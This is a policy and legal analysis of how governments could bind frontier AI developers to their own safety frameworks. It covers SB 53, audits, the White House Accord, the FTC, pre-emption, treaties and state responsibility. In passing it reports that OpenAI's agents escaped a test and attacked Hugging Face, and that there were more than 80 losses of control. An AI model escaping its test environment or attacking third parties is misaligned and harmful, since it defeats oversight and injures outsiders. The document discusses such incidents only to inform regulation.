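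Reputation may matter more than money, and companies can lose it by withdrawing a promise as well as by breaking one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. The author also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was kinder about the withdrawal itself, because he thought it better to give up a commitment officially than to break it silently later.

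A law like SB 53 makes breaking a promise more embarrassing, because a breach can end in a public lawsuit, but it does much less to make withdrawing one embarrassing. So it probably pushes companies to withdraw promises they aren't sure they can keep, though the fines are only a small part of the reason.

### Whether firm promises do any good

Some of the promises that companies withdraw may have been worthless, in which case the public is better off knowing it can't rely on them. But Anthropic's experience suggests that others had an effect. The company says its policy's requirements pushed it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It applied the full set of safeguards to relevant models in May 2025, and some other companies have since built similar classifiers.

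The value of the pledge to pause is harder to judge. Anthropic put those safeguards in place at a reasonable cost, so it never had to show whether it would have stopped without them. Still, the threat of having to stop may have made staff hurry, and a roadmap of goals that the company grades itself on gives them less reason to hurry.

The objection is therefore partly right. Companies can weaken their frameworks, they have some legal reason to do so, and some of what they give up is useful. There are four common replies.

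### Minimum content

The most direct response is to require every framework to contain certain promises, as the EU Code already does for its signatories. If California added a condition for halting development to the ten matters that frameworks must address, a company that left it out would break the law.

But companies may treat the legal minimum as all they need to do. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is designed to meet "the baseline legal requirements". A company can still withdraw any promise that goes beyond those requirements.

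Legislators can also choose the wrong minimum. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and the next threshold. The company later concluded that nobody could confidently predict the right buffer, and in 2024 it replaced the number with informal estimates. If a law had copied the number in 2023, companies might still be calculating a figure they couldn't justify.

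A law that requires a company to have a condition for halting, and a named person who applies it, should last longer than one that prescribes a test. But without a prescribed test, a regulator finds it harder to judge whether the test the company chose was good enough.

### Published reasons for every change

SB 53's 30-day rule for justifying changes takes away almost none of companies' flexibility, and it makes it harder for them to drop a promise quietly. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 of its policy let outsiders see which parts of the old version had failed and debate whether the company had drawn the right conclusion.

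But a company can nearly always find a reason to change its framework. Anthropic gave one for each of its earlier changes, and some were good. The legal duty to explain changes also covers only the framework the law requires, so a company could rewrite its voluntary policy without explaining why. Anthropic's rule for its voluntary policy is stricter than California's, because the company promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. A country could make this timing a legal requirement.

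### A rule against weakening

A law could instead forbid companies to weaken their frameworks. That would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge if the pledge had been in its legal framework. But it would also give a company writing its first framework a strong reason to promise very little, because the company could never withdraw a promise.

Regulators would also struggle to decide what counts as weaker. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, saying that the new one better matched the danger it was worried about. In the same update, it replaced its commitment to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance with a commitment to share them with at least 200 employees. The second change plainly weakens the framework, though it may be sensible for security. To judge the first, a regulator would have to know which models each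 version of the threshold would cover.

A country could do better with a narrower rule that requires a company to assess each model under the framework in force when it began testing that model, unless the regulator agreed to an exception. The company could still improve its methods for the next model, but if the current model failed a test, the company couldn't respond by dropping a safeguard. It might have to finish some outdated tests, which could take a few weeks. That delay seems reasonable, because a company is most tempted to change its own rules in the weeks before a release.

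### Independent audits

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should make it harder for companies to hide broken promises. The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Mondaq. The state's attorney general can ask for a copy of the full report.

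New York dropped a similar audit requirement from its law after months of negotiation, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. In Illinois, technology groups argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The center calls this a weak argument, since everyone has until 2028 to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill, so at least some of the developers most affected find audits tolerable.

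Audits reduce flexibility somewhat, because auditors can check a fixed procedure more easily than a scientific judgment, and companies may keep an old test simply because it is easy to document. Audits could also make dilution worse. In the illustration above, suppose the attorney general discovers one missed test in five without audits and all of them with audits. The expected cost of a firm promise then rises fivefold, while a vague promise remains almost as safe as before. Unless the law also sets minimum content, a company that expects an audit has even more reason to write a framework it can't violate.

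## The signatories' home countries and what their governments can promise

To meet an entry condition, a country needs a legislature that will pass the law, an authority that will enforce it, and a government that will promise both to other countries. For more than half of the companies that signed in Seoul, the government that could make the promise doesn't control the authority that enforces the law.

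### Twenty companies in six countries

Nine of the sixteen original signatories in AGORA's copy of the commitments have their headquarters in the United States. Of the four that signed later, Magic and NVIDIA are American, and MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese. The table shows which law, if any, bound each company to its own framework at the start of December 2026. "If large enough" means SB 53 applies only if the company trains a model above California's computing threshold.

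| Company | Home country | Published a framework by December 2025 | Law binding it to its own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | SB 53 |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | SB 53 |
| Amazon | United States | Yes | SB 53, if large enough |
| Google | United States | Yes | SB 53, if large enough |
| Meta | United States | Yes | SB 53, if large enough |
| Microsoft | United States | Yes | SB 53, if large enough |
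| NVIDIA | United States | Yes | SB 53, if large enough |
| xAI | United States | Yes | SB 53, if large enough |
| IBM | United States | No | SB 53, if large enough |
| Magic | United States | Yes | Probably none |
| Inflection AI | United States | No | Probably none |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | No | None known |
| MiniMax | China | No | None known |
| 01.AI | China | No | None known |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | None in Korea; SB 53, if large enough |
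| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | No | None in Korea; SB 53, if large enough |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Yes | None known |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | No | None known |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | None in Canada |
| Mistral AI | France | No | None in France, though the EU AI Act applies |

Magic and Inflection AI probably earn too little to be covered by California's requirement that developers have a safety framework. Samsung and Naver earn far more than the revenue threshold, so if either developed a very large model, it would be covered by the California law, which has no counterpart in South Korea. Nine of the twenty signatories, including Cohere and Mistral, have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code is voluntary.

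A coalition without the United States would include the home countries of at most nine of the twenty companies, or six if China also stayed out. The coalition would also have little to enforce. Of the twelve companies with published frameworks, only Cohere, G42 and Naver have their headquarters outside the United States, and Stelling and colleagues gave their two lowest scores to Cohere and Naver.

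The governments that have shown the most interest are home to even fewer of the companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The first reports counted only six. Only two of the twenty companies, Cohere and Mistral, come from those nine countries. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, although the US government did not.

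Some leading developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments. A coalition that defined its duties by the list of signatories would leave them out, along with any company that reaches the frontier later.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". (The administration prefers this term to "artificial intelligence", and an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use it where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.) The accord describes four layers of control:

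1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, during training as well as after release
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

California doesn't require the third layer, and the first covers training, where it is disputed how far the EU AI Act applies. But the signatories wrote only that "we believe each company should implement" the layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards. The writer's team used to negotiate agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign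 investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and the accord meets none of these requirements.

Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* overstates the document by claiming that it "mandates" the four layers. The article does quote a firmer sentence, in which the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that never hired an auditor would therefore break that commitment without breaking any law. Mondaq notes that the accord names no supervising agency and sets no penalties. The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or require companies to publish the results.

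The auditor would check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. In this respect, the accord resembles a duty on companies to follow their own frameworks, but without legal force. It also covers only six of the eleven American companies that signed in Seoul, leaving out Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic and Microsoft.

Trump's signature adds little for other countries, because the accord gives the federal government no duties. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that likes the accord's flexibility, objects that it doesn't specify when the government may intervene or with what tools. The government has a rulebook for frontier models, but in August it was keeping the contents private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A coalition could not accept a secret rulebook as proof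 that a country had met an entry condition.

### Whether a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. The Cato Institute mentions a view that companies exposed themselves to this ban by making their commitments public. If so, the United States may already have a national way to enforce safety promises.

Under its long-standing policy, the FTC must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and that the claim mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

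Suppose a developer says on its website that it runs an uplift trial before every release, and a drug company chooses its model partly for that reason. The FTC has a good case if the developer has quietly stopped running the trials, but almost none if the developer wrote only that it believes companies should run them. A promise to run a trial before the next release is harder to enforce, because the developer may have meant it at the time and changed its mind later. The FTC would have to argue that the developer never intended to keep the promise, or that it left the promise online after abandoning it.

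The accord's main sentence is therefore a weak basis for a case. The companies' own frameworks are a better basis, particularly where they describe current practice. For example, the FTC could check whether OpenAI runs its models in a sandbox, as the company says it does.

A bigger obstacle is that the FTC's test concerns customers, while severe risks fall mostly on other people. A customer may not care whether a developer protects its model weights from theft, so the FTC could struggle to show that a false claim about that protection influenced anyone's purchase.

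The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, which can last twenty years and require outside assessments, and it can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook came under such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The penalty was large, but it came seven years after the order, which is a long time in AI development.

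Other governments have accepted this kind of enforcement before. Since 2000, a series of arrangements between the EU and the United States has allowed personal data to flow from the EU to American companies that publicly promise to follow certain privacy principles. The FTC treats a broken promise as deception. The EU's highest court struck down the first two arrangements, mainly because of US government surveillance. A coalition could copy the idea by asking developers to make a standard public pledge to follow their frameworks.

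It would be a fallback, though, because it would not cover companies that made no pledge, and the FTC would still choose its own cases. The agency's current priorities are not encouraging either, because in July it proposed a policy that would undercut some US states' AI laws.

### Attempts to override US state laws

Pre-emption means federal law displaces US state law. This matters to a coalition because it could remove the United States' only legal duties on companies to follow their own frameworks, without replacing those duties.

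Congress has so far refused to block US states' AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump tried to block them without Congress. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The FTC stated in its July proposal that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

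Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stresses that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel a US state's law. He is probably right on the central point, because a president's policy preference isn't a law, and SB 53 remains in force.

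Yet the administration can discourage US states without winning in court. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a bill to make large developers publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Both outcomes might have had other causes, but legislators in other states have probably noticed what happened.

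Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, told a panel in December that conflicting requirements hit smaller businesses hardest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI. The argument has little force for safety frameworks, because the US states' laws on them cover only very large developers, which can probably use one document to comply with all the laws.

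Still, there is a good case for a federal law on this subject. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, opposes broad pre-emption, but he told the same panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants US states to keep control of matters such as deepfakes and children's safety online. Under that division, the government that joined a coalition would also regulate frontier developers.

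### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would give the United States a federal own-framework duty. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. Large developers would have to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. These are the same verbs as in California's law, but the bill differs from that law in several ways:

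- A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks.
- Independent auditors would check every year whether each large developer had complied.
- Fines would be up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that skipped a promised test and left the model on sale for a hundred days could owe $100 million for one violation.
- The summary lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident and doesn't mention injury. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the 80-odd occasions on which it lost control of its agents.
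- The very largest developers would need a licensed outside organization to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it.

The bill defines a large developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has more than $50 million in revenue. The spending test improves on California's definition, but a laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt from the framework duty.

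The Commerce Department could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal body could restrict a model on those grounds. Other countries could rely on this arrangement because they could read the legal test and see who applies it, which they could not do with the sudden directive against Anthropic's models in June.

As introduced, the bill would stop US states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office named SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November she published a summary of a new version that would override only state laws that are less protective, but she has not released the text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hasn't accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The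 new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

Ted Lieu, a senior House Democrat, has a different bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems, but it wouldn't bind a company to its framework. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that he introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but that the attack began in a test and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

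None of these bills had become law by 2 December 2026. Any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster. Overriding a veto would take about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A federal own-framework duty therefore depends on Republican votes and probably on Trump, who so far has preferred voluntary commitments.

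### A treaty or an executive agreement

The federal government could try to join first and deal with domestic law afterwards. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, or 67 if all of them vote. Even then, a treaty often binds companies and US states only after Congress passes a law to carry it out.

The United States can have a duty to another country that its president cannot make a US state fulfill, as happened in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the instruction was binding on Texas, which then executed one of the prisoners.

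A coalition could run into the same problem with California. The federal government could promise that American developers will follow their frameworks, but it could not order California's attorney general to sue one that didn't, because the Supreme Court has held that the federal government may not conscript state officials to run federal programmes. It also could not stop California from repealing SB 53.

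A president can also make executive agreements without the Senate. These are quicker, but a president acting alone can't use one to impose a new framework duty on companies, and might accidentally weaken the existing duties. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with foreign policy that the president had set out in executive agreements. If a president agreed with other countries that American developers would regulate themselves, companies could argue that SB 53 conflicted with the agreement. A coalition should insist on wording that protects stricter US state laws.

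California can't solve the problem by joining on its own, because the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for other binding agreements with foreign governments. California could share information under a non-binding memorandum, but SB 53 would still limit who may see incident reports.

The most reliable approach would be for Congress to require companies to follow their own frameworks, and for the president then to promise other countries that federal agencies will enforce that law. A simple executive agreement might be enough for that promise, because the necessary law would already exist. Until Congress acts, the federal government can promise much less. It could agree not to challenge SB 53 in court and to have the FTC look into companies' broken promises. The June directive showed that the government can stop a company from serving foreigners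 almost overnight, but no statute lets it make the same company run a test the company promised.

### Mistral, France and the EU

France can sign treaties without help from its regions, but it has handed this area of law to the EU. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If Mistral ignored its framework, the French government could complain to the Commission, but no French authority could investigate or fine the company under those rules.

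France probably couldn't fill the gap by passing its own version of SB 53 either. The AI Act is largely meant to set the same rules for companies throughout the EU, and it generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on developing or selling AI systems. A French law that made Mistral follow its framework would be open to legal challenge.

It is also doubtful whether France could legally make the promise. Under the EU's treaties, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or change their scope. An agreement on what frontier developers must do would very likely fall under this rule. When the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in 2024, the Commission signed on the EU's behalf.

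So the EU itself would have to join, alone or together with its member states. The Council, where national governments sit, would authorize the talks, and the Commission would normally negotiate. The European Parliament would probably have to consent before the Council concluded the agreement. This process is slow, but the promise would come from the institution that supervises Mistral and can fine it. The Commission also has less reason than the French government to be lenient with a leading French company.

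France, Finland and the Netherlands could sign the Paris Call without these steps because it isn't binding. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", according to Government.nl. For Mistral, the competent authority is the Commission, which is not a national authority, and the EU is not on the list of signatories.

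If the EU stayed out, France could still commit to actions it controls, such as lending government experts for evaluations, sharing intelligence about threats, and pressing in the AI Board for stricter enforcement. These commitments would be useful, but they would not make France answerable for Mistral's framework. A coalition that admitted France because of the AI Act would be accepting France's promise about how the EU will act.

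Even if the EU joined, the coalition would first have to accept Article 55 and the Code as equivalent to an own-framework duty.

### South Korea

South Korea has fewer constitutional complications. Its national government makes treaties, and its science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026.

Article 32 of the Act covers AI systems whose training passes a computing threshold. A decree sets this threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the ministry on how it has done both. The decree adds conditions about how advanced and consequential the system is, so these duties may not yet apply to any Korean model.

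The Act doesn't require a company to publish a safety framework or to follow one it has published. If Naver, which has a framework, trained a large enough model and skipped a test it had promised, the ministry could act if Naver's remaining work fell short of Article 32, but not simply because Naver had skipped the test. The result would be much the same under the EU's Article 55, though the penalties there are far larger. A company that breaches Article 32 risks a fine only if it then disobeys the ministry's order to correct the problem. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

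Even so, South Korea may be able to meet an entry condition more easily than any other home country. It already has a threshold, a duty to manage risks and a responsible ministry. Its legislature would have to add a duty to write, publish and follow a framework, and raise the fines enough for a large company to notice. The South Korean government hosted the Seoul summit but has so far not signed the Paris Call, so it may be less willing than able to join.

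### Canada

Canada has no law that requires Cohere to write a safety framework or follow the one it has. A federal bill on AI lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Since then the government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments, including the Paris Call. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the declaration but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

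Canada's government has also announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, the only Canadian company on the Seoul list. If Cohere missed a promised test before an important release, the government would have to choose between enforcing the framework and protecting its investment. An independent regulator would reduce this conflict of interest, and other members would have good reason to ask for one.

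Canada has a milder version of the American problem. Its federal government can sign a treaty on any subject, but since a 1937 ruling it has needed the provinces to pass the necessary laws where the subject falls within their powers. Ottawa could probably regulate catastrophic AI risks through its own powers over trade or criminal law, so the provinces' role is more likely to delay a Canadian law than to prevent one.

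### The United Arab Emirates

Abu Dhabi's government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. The institute is the research arm of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council.

G42's shareholders include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 for a minority stake. The company doesn't publish a full breakdown of its ownership. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The state therefore has a financial interest in G42 and close personal ties to its leadership, though it would be too simple to call the company a government agency.

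The UAE's federal government would normally be the one to join a coalition, but the institute belongs to a single emirate, Abu Dhabi. This matters little in practice because Abu Dhabi's ruler is also the country's president. He could probably get the institute or G42 to follow a framework faster than any other leader on the list could get a company in their own country to do so.

Other countries would have trouble believing the UAE's promise, though. The UAE doesn't appear to have a law that binds a developer to its framework, and any regulator it created would be supervising the government's own projects. (The law of state responsibility determines whether a state-owned developer's acts legally count as the country's own.) A coalition could reasonably ask for outside evaluators with direct access to the models.

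G42 accepted something similar when Microsoft invested in it. The two companies announced a binding agreement with assurances to the American and Emirati governments about security and responsible development. A company that needs foreign chips and capital can evidently make enforceable promises without waiting for a law at home, although the terms of such contracts are usually secret.

### China

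China's national government could both join a coalition and enforce the coalition's rules. It already regulates AI services more tightly than most countries. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. But the measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they don't address the dangers of internal use.

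They also don't require a developer to follow its own framework. To impose that requirement, China would first have to make the three Chinese signatories write frameworks.

Access to advanced chips is probably the strongest incentive a coalition could offer China, but the United States controls much of the supply. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, but that none had been delivered. Members of Congress now want to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A coalition would need the United States as a member to offer those chips, and even then Congress might already have banned their sale.

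## When international law makes a country answerable for a private company

When a developer breaks its own safety framework, its home country usually hasn't broken international law. A country answers for its own acts, and a private company's acts don't normally count as the country's. A coalition agreement could change this, as other agreements have for seabed miners and satellite operators.

The default rules come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles aren't a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, the binding rules that arise when countries consistently follow a practice because they consider it legally required. A country is responsible for an act only if the act is legally its own ("attributable" to it) and breaches one of its international obligations.

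### When a company's act counts as its country's own

A company's act is attributable to a country mainly in three situations:

- Under Article 4, when the company is an organ of the state, as a ministry or a police force is.
- Under Article 5, when the law gives the company governmental authority and the company is using it at the time. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it detains a passenger, but not when it sells a ticket.
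- Under Article 8, when the company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that funding and supporting the contra rebels in Nicaragua did not by itself make the United States responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. A UN tribunal later applied a looser test of "overall control" to armed groups in Bosnia, though it was deciding a different legal question.

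The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July met none of these tests. OpenAI is not a US government body and was not using public powers, and nothing in the public record suggests that officials directed the test from which the agents escaped. The attack was therefore not an act of the United States. It would not have been one even if a US agency had licensed OpenAI or inspected it every week, because supervising a company is different from directing what it does.

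A private developer can still sometimes act for its government. Anthropic took its newest models offline in June to comply with a US directive, so other countries could treat the withdrawal as an act of the United States. The same would be true if a government told a developer to skip a promised uplift trial so that the army could have the model sooner.

### State-owned developers

State ownership alone doesn't make a company's acts attributable to the state. Baetens (2021) points out that state-owned companies blur the distinction between public and private that international law relies on, but that they have their own legal personality, so their home state in principle isn't responsible for what they do. *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, from the Berne Union, an association of export credit and investment insurers, describes state-owned companies' conduct as only "exceptionally"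 attributable to the state.

A tribunal that settled claims between Iran and the United States held Iran responsible in cases where the state had used its control of a company to get a particular result. It did not hold Iran responsible when a state-owned oil company seized an American firm's property, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure.

Suppose the Technology Innovation Institute, which the Abu Dhabi government owns, adopted a framework and then skipped a test it required. Other countries could argue that the institute is a state organ because it belongs to a government research council. Article 4 also covers the organs of territorial units such as Abu Dhabi. The UAE could answer that the institute develops and releases models much as a private company does. The outcome would depend on the institute's status in UAE law and how it works in practice.

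G42 would be a harder case. Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, but the other countries would have to show that the government directed the decision to skip the test. If he approved it as chairman to meet a launch date, it was probably a business decision. Outsiders would seldom have the evidence to tell in which role he acted.

A coalition could avoid this argument, because countries may agree to stricter rules than the default ones. Members could accept direct responsibility for any developer their government owns or controls. That seems fair, since a government that can order a developer to run a test has little excuse when the developer doesn't run it.

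### Why California's inaction would count as American

Article 4 also matters for the United States because it covers the organs of a federation's constituent parts as well as those of its central government. If the United States promised to enforce safety frameworks and California's attorney general ignored a clear breach, the United States would have broken its promise. It could not defend itself by arguing that its constitution prevents the federal government from giving the attorney general orders.

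The ICJ applied this rule in 1999, when Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. It ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution while the case continued. It added that Arizona's governor had to comply with the country's international commitments, but Arizona executed LaGrand.

Federal countries sometimes negotiate a "federal clause" in a treaty, which limits their obligations in matters that their states or provinces control. The United States would probably ask a coalition for one. But California's SB 53 was the only American law in force in December 2026 that bound developers to their own frameworks, so a broad federal clause would exempt the United States from nearly everything the coalition wanted it to do.

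### Duties of result and duties of conduct

A country can be responsible for its own failure to control people whose acts are not attributable to it. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held that the initial attack was not Iran's act. But Iran had a duty to protect the embassy and had done nothing, which was a breach of its own. (Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, the militants' acts became Iran's as well.)

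The duty to protect the embassy was a duty of due diligence, the standard of effort that international law expects of a country in preventing harm by private actors under its control. The most useful explanation of due diligence for this subject is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on deep-seabed mining. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) gave the opinion unanimously.

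The Chamber held that a country's "responsibility to ensure" that a mining company follows the rules is an obligation of conduct. This requires the country "to do the utmost" to obtain a result, whereas an obligation of result requires the country to achieve it. The Chamber explained that treaties often use "ensure" as a compromise, when it would be unreasonable to hold a country liable for every violation by a private party but unsatisfactory to hold it responsible for none.

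Suppose Canada has joined a coalition, and a Canadian developer releases a model without the uplift trial it promised in its framework. Canada's obligations depend on what it agreed to.

| What Canada agreed to do | Kind of duty | Is Canada in breach when the developer skips the trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Have a law in force that binds developers to their frameworks | Result | No, as long as the law is in force |
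| Make proper efforts to enforce that law | Conduct | Only if its authority did too little |
| Guarantee that developers follow their frameworks | Result | Yes, at once, whatever its authority did |

The other members would have to judge Canada's efforts by what its authority did. If the authority regularly demanded test records and the developer gave it convincing forgeries, Canada would have a good defence. If an employee had reported the missing trial and the authority dropped the matter because the government had invested in the developer, Canada would almost certainly be in breach. Canada would probably also be in breach if the authority never asked for records at all. The Chamber noted a 2010 ICJ ruling on pulp mills on a river between Argentina and Uruguay, which held that due diligence involves "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing rules, including monitoring private operators.

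Other members could use that judgment against the United States if it relied on SB 53, which gives California's attorney general no power to inspect a developer. The attorney general could reply that whistleblowers and subpoenas have worked well enough, since his office learned about more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, but it learned of them only after an attack that was already widely known.

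### How much effort is enough

The Chamber declined to define due diligence precisely, because the standard changes with scientific knowledge and is stricter for riskier activities. The standard for AI could rise quickly. An authority might be excused for being unable to interpret an uplift trial in 2026, when few people can, but less readily once other members have trained evaluators and offered to lend them.

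The Chamber also held that a country must act when the evidence of danger is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The ambiguous results of Anthropic's biology tests are evidence of this kind. A regulator that waited for proof that a model had crossed a threshold might therefore fail to meet this duty.

This part of the opinion is limited because the Chamber relied partly on mining regulations that expressly require precaution, and found only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. A coalition that wants its members to act on uncertain test results should therefore write that requirement into its agreement.

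Countries already have some duties of this kind without a coalition. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a country must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other countries' rights. If the US government knew that an American developer's AI agents were attacking hospitals in Norway and did nothing, Norway could invoke that rule, although governments disagree about how it applies to cyberattacks. But the rule concerns injury to other countries, so it would not oblige the United States to act if a developer skipped a test and nobody was harmed.

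### Sponsoring a deep-seabed miner

Deep-seabed mining is the closest existing model for making a country answerable for a company's promises. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority manages its minerals. A company may explore for them only if a country that is party to the convention sponsors it and it has a contract with the Authority.

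Article 139 of the convention requires sponsoring countries to ensure that their companies follow the rules. Annex III, article 4(4), extends this to the terms of the company's contract. But if a country has adopted laws and taken administrative measures "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance, it isn't liable for damage its company causes. The Authority's council asked the Chamber what this meant after Nauru, a Pacific island country with about ten thousand people, had sponsored a company and worried that an accident could bankrupt the country.

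The Chamber answered that the sponsoring country isn't a party to the contract but must still make sure the company keeps it. The treaty binds only countries, so each country must use its power over the company to make the company's obligations enforceable at home. The entry condition would work almost the same way with a safety framework in place of the contract. OpenAI's framework would not bind the United States, but the United States would have to make sure that someone could enforce the framework against OpenAI.

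#### A law, and someone to apply it

The Chamber said a country could not do its duty by signing a contract with the company instead of passing a law, partly because the convention expressly calls for laws. It also gave two reasons that aren't specific to mining. Outsiders couldn't invoke such a contract against the country, and they might never see it, so they would struggle to verify that the country had done its part.

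Both reasons apply to the assurances that G42 gave when Microsoft invested in it. They are binding, but another coalition member could not read or enforce them. The White House Accord is public, but it gives outsiders nothing to enforce.

A law alone isn't enough either. The Chamber said that countries may also need administrative measures, which can include "active supervision" of the company, and that they should keep their measures under review. Otherwise, it let each country choose its measures, as long as they are reasonable and not arbitrary. A coalition could take the same approach to equivalent laws. South Korea would not have to copy SB 53, but it would have to explain why a maximum fine of about $20,000 was a reasonable way to make Samsung comply.

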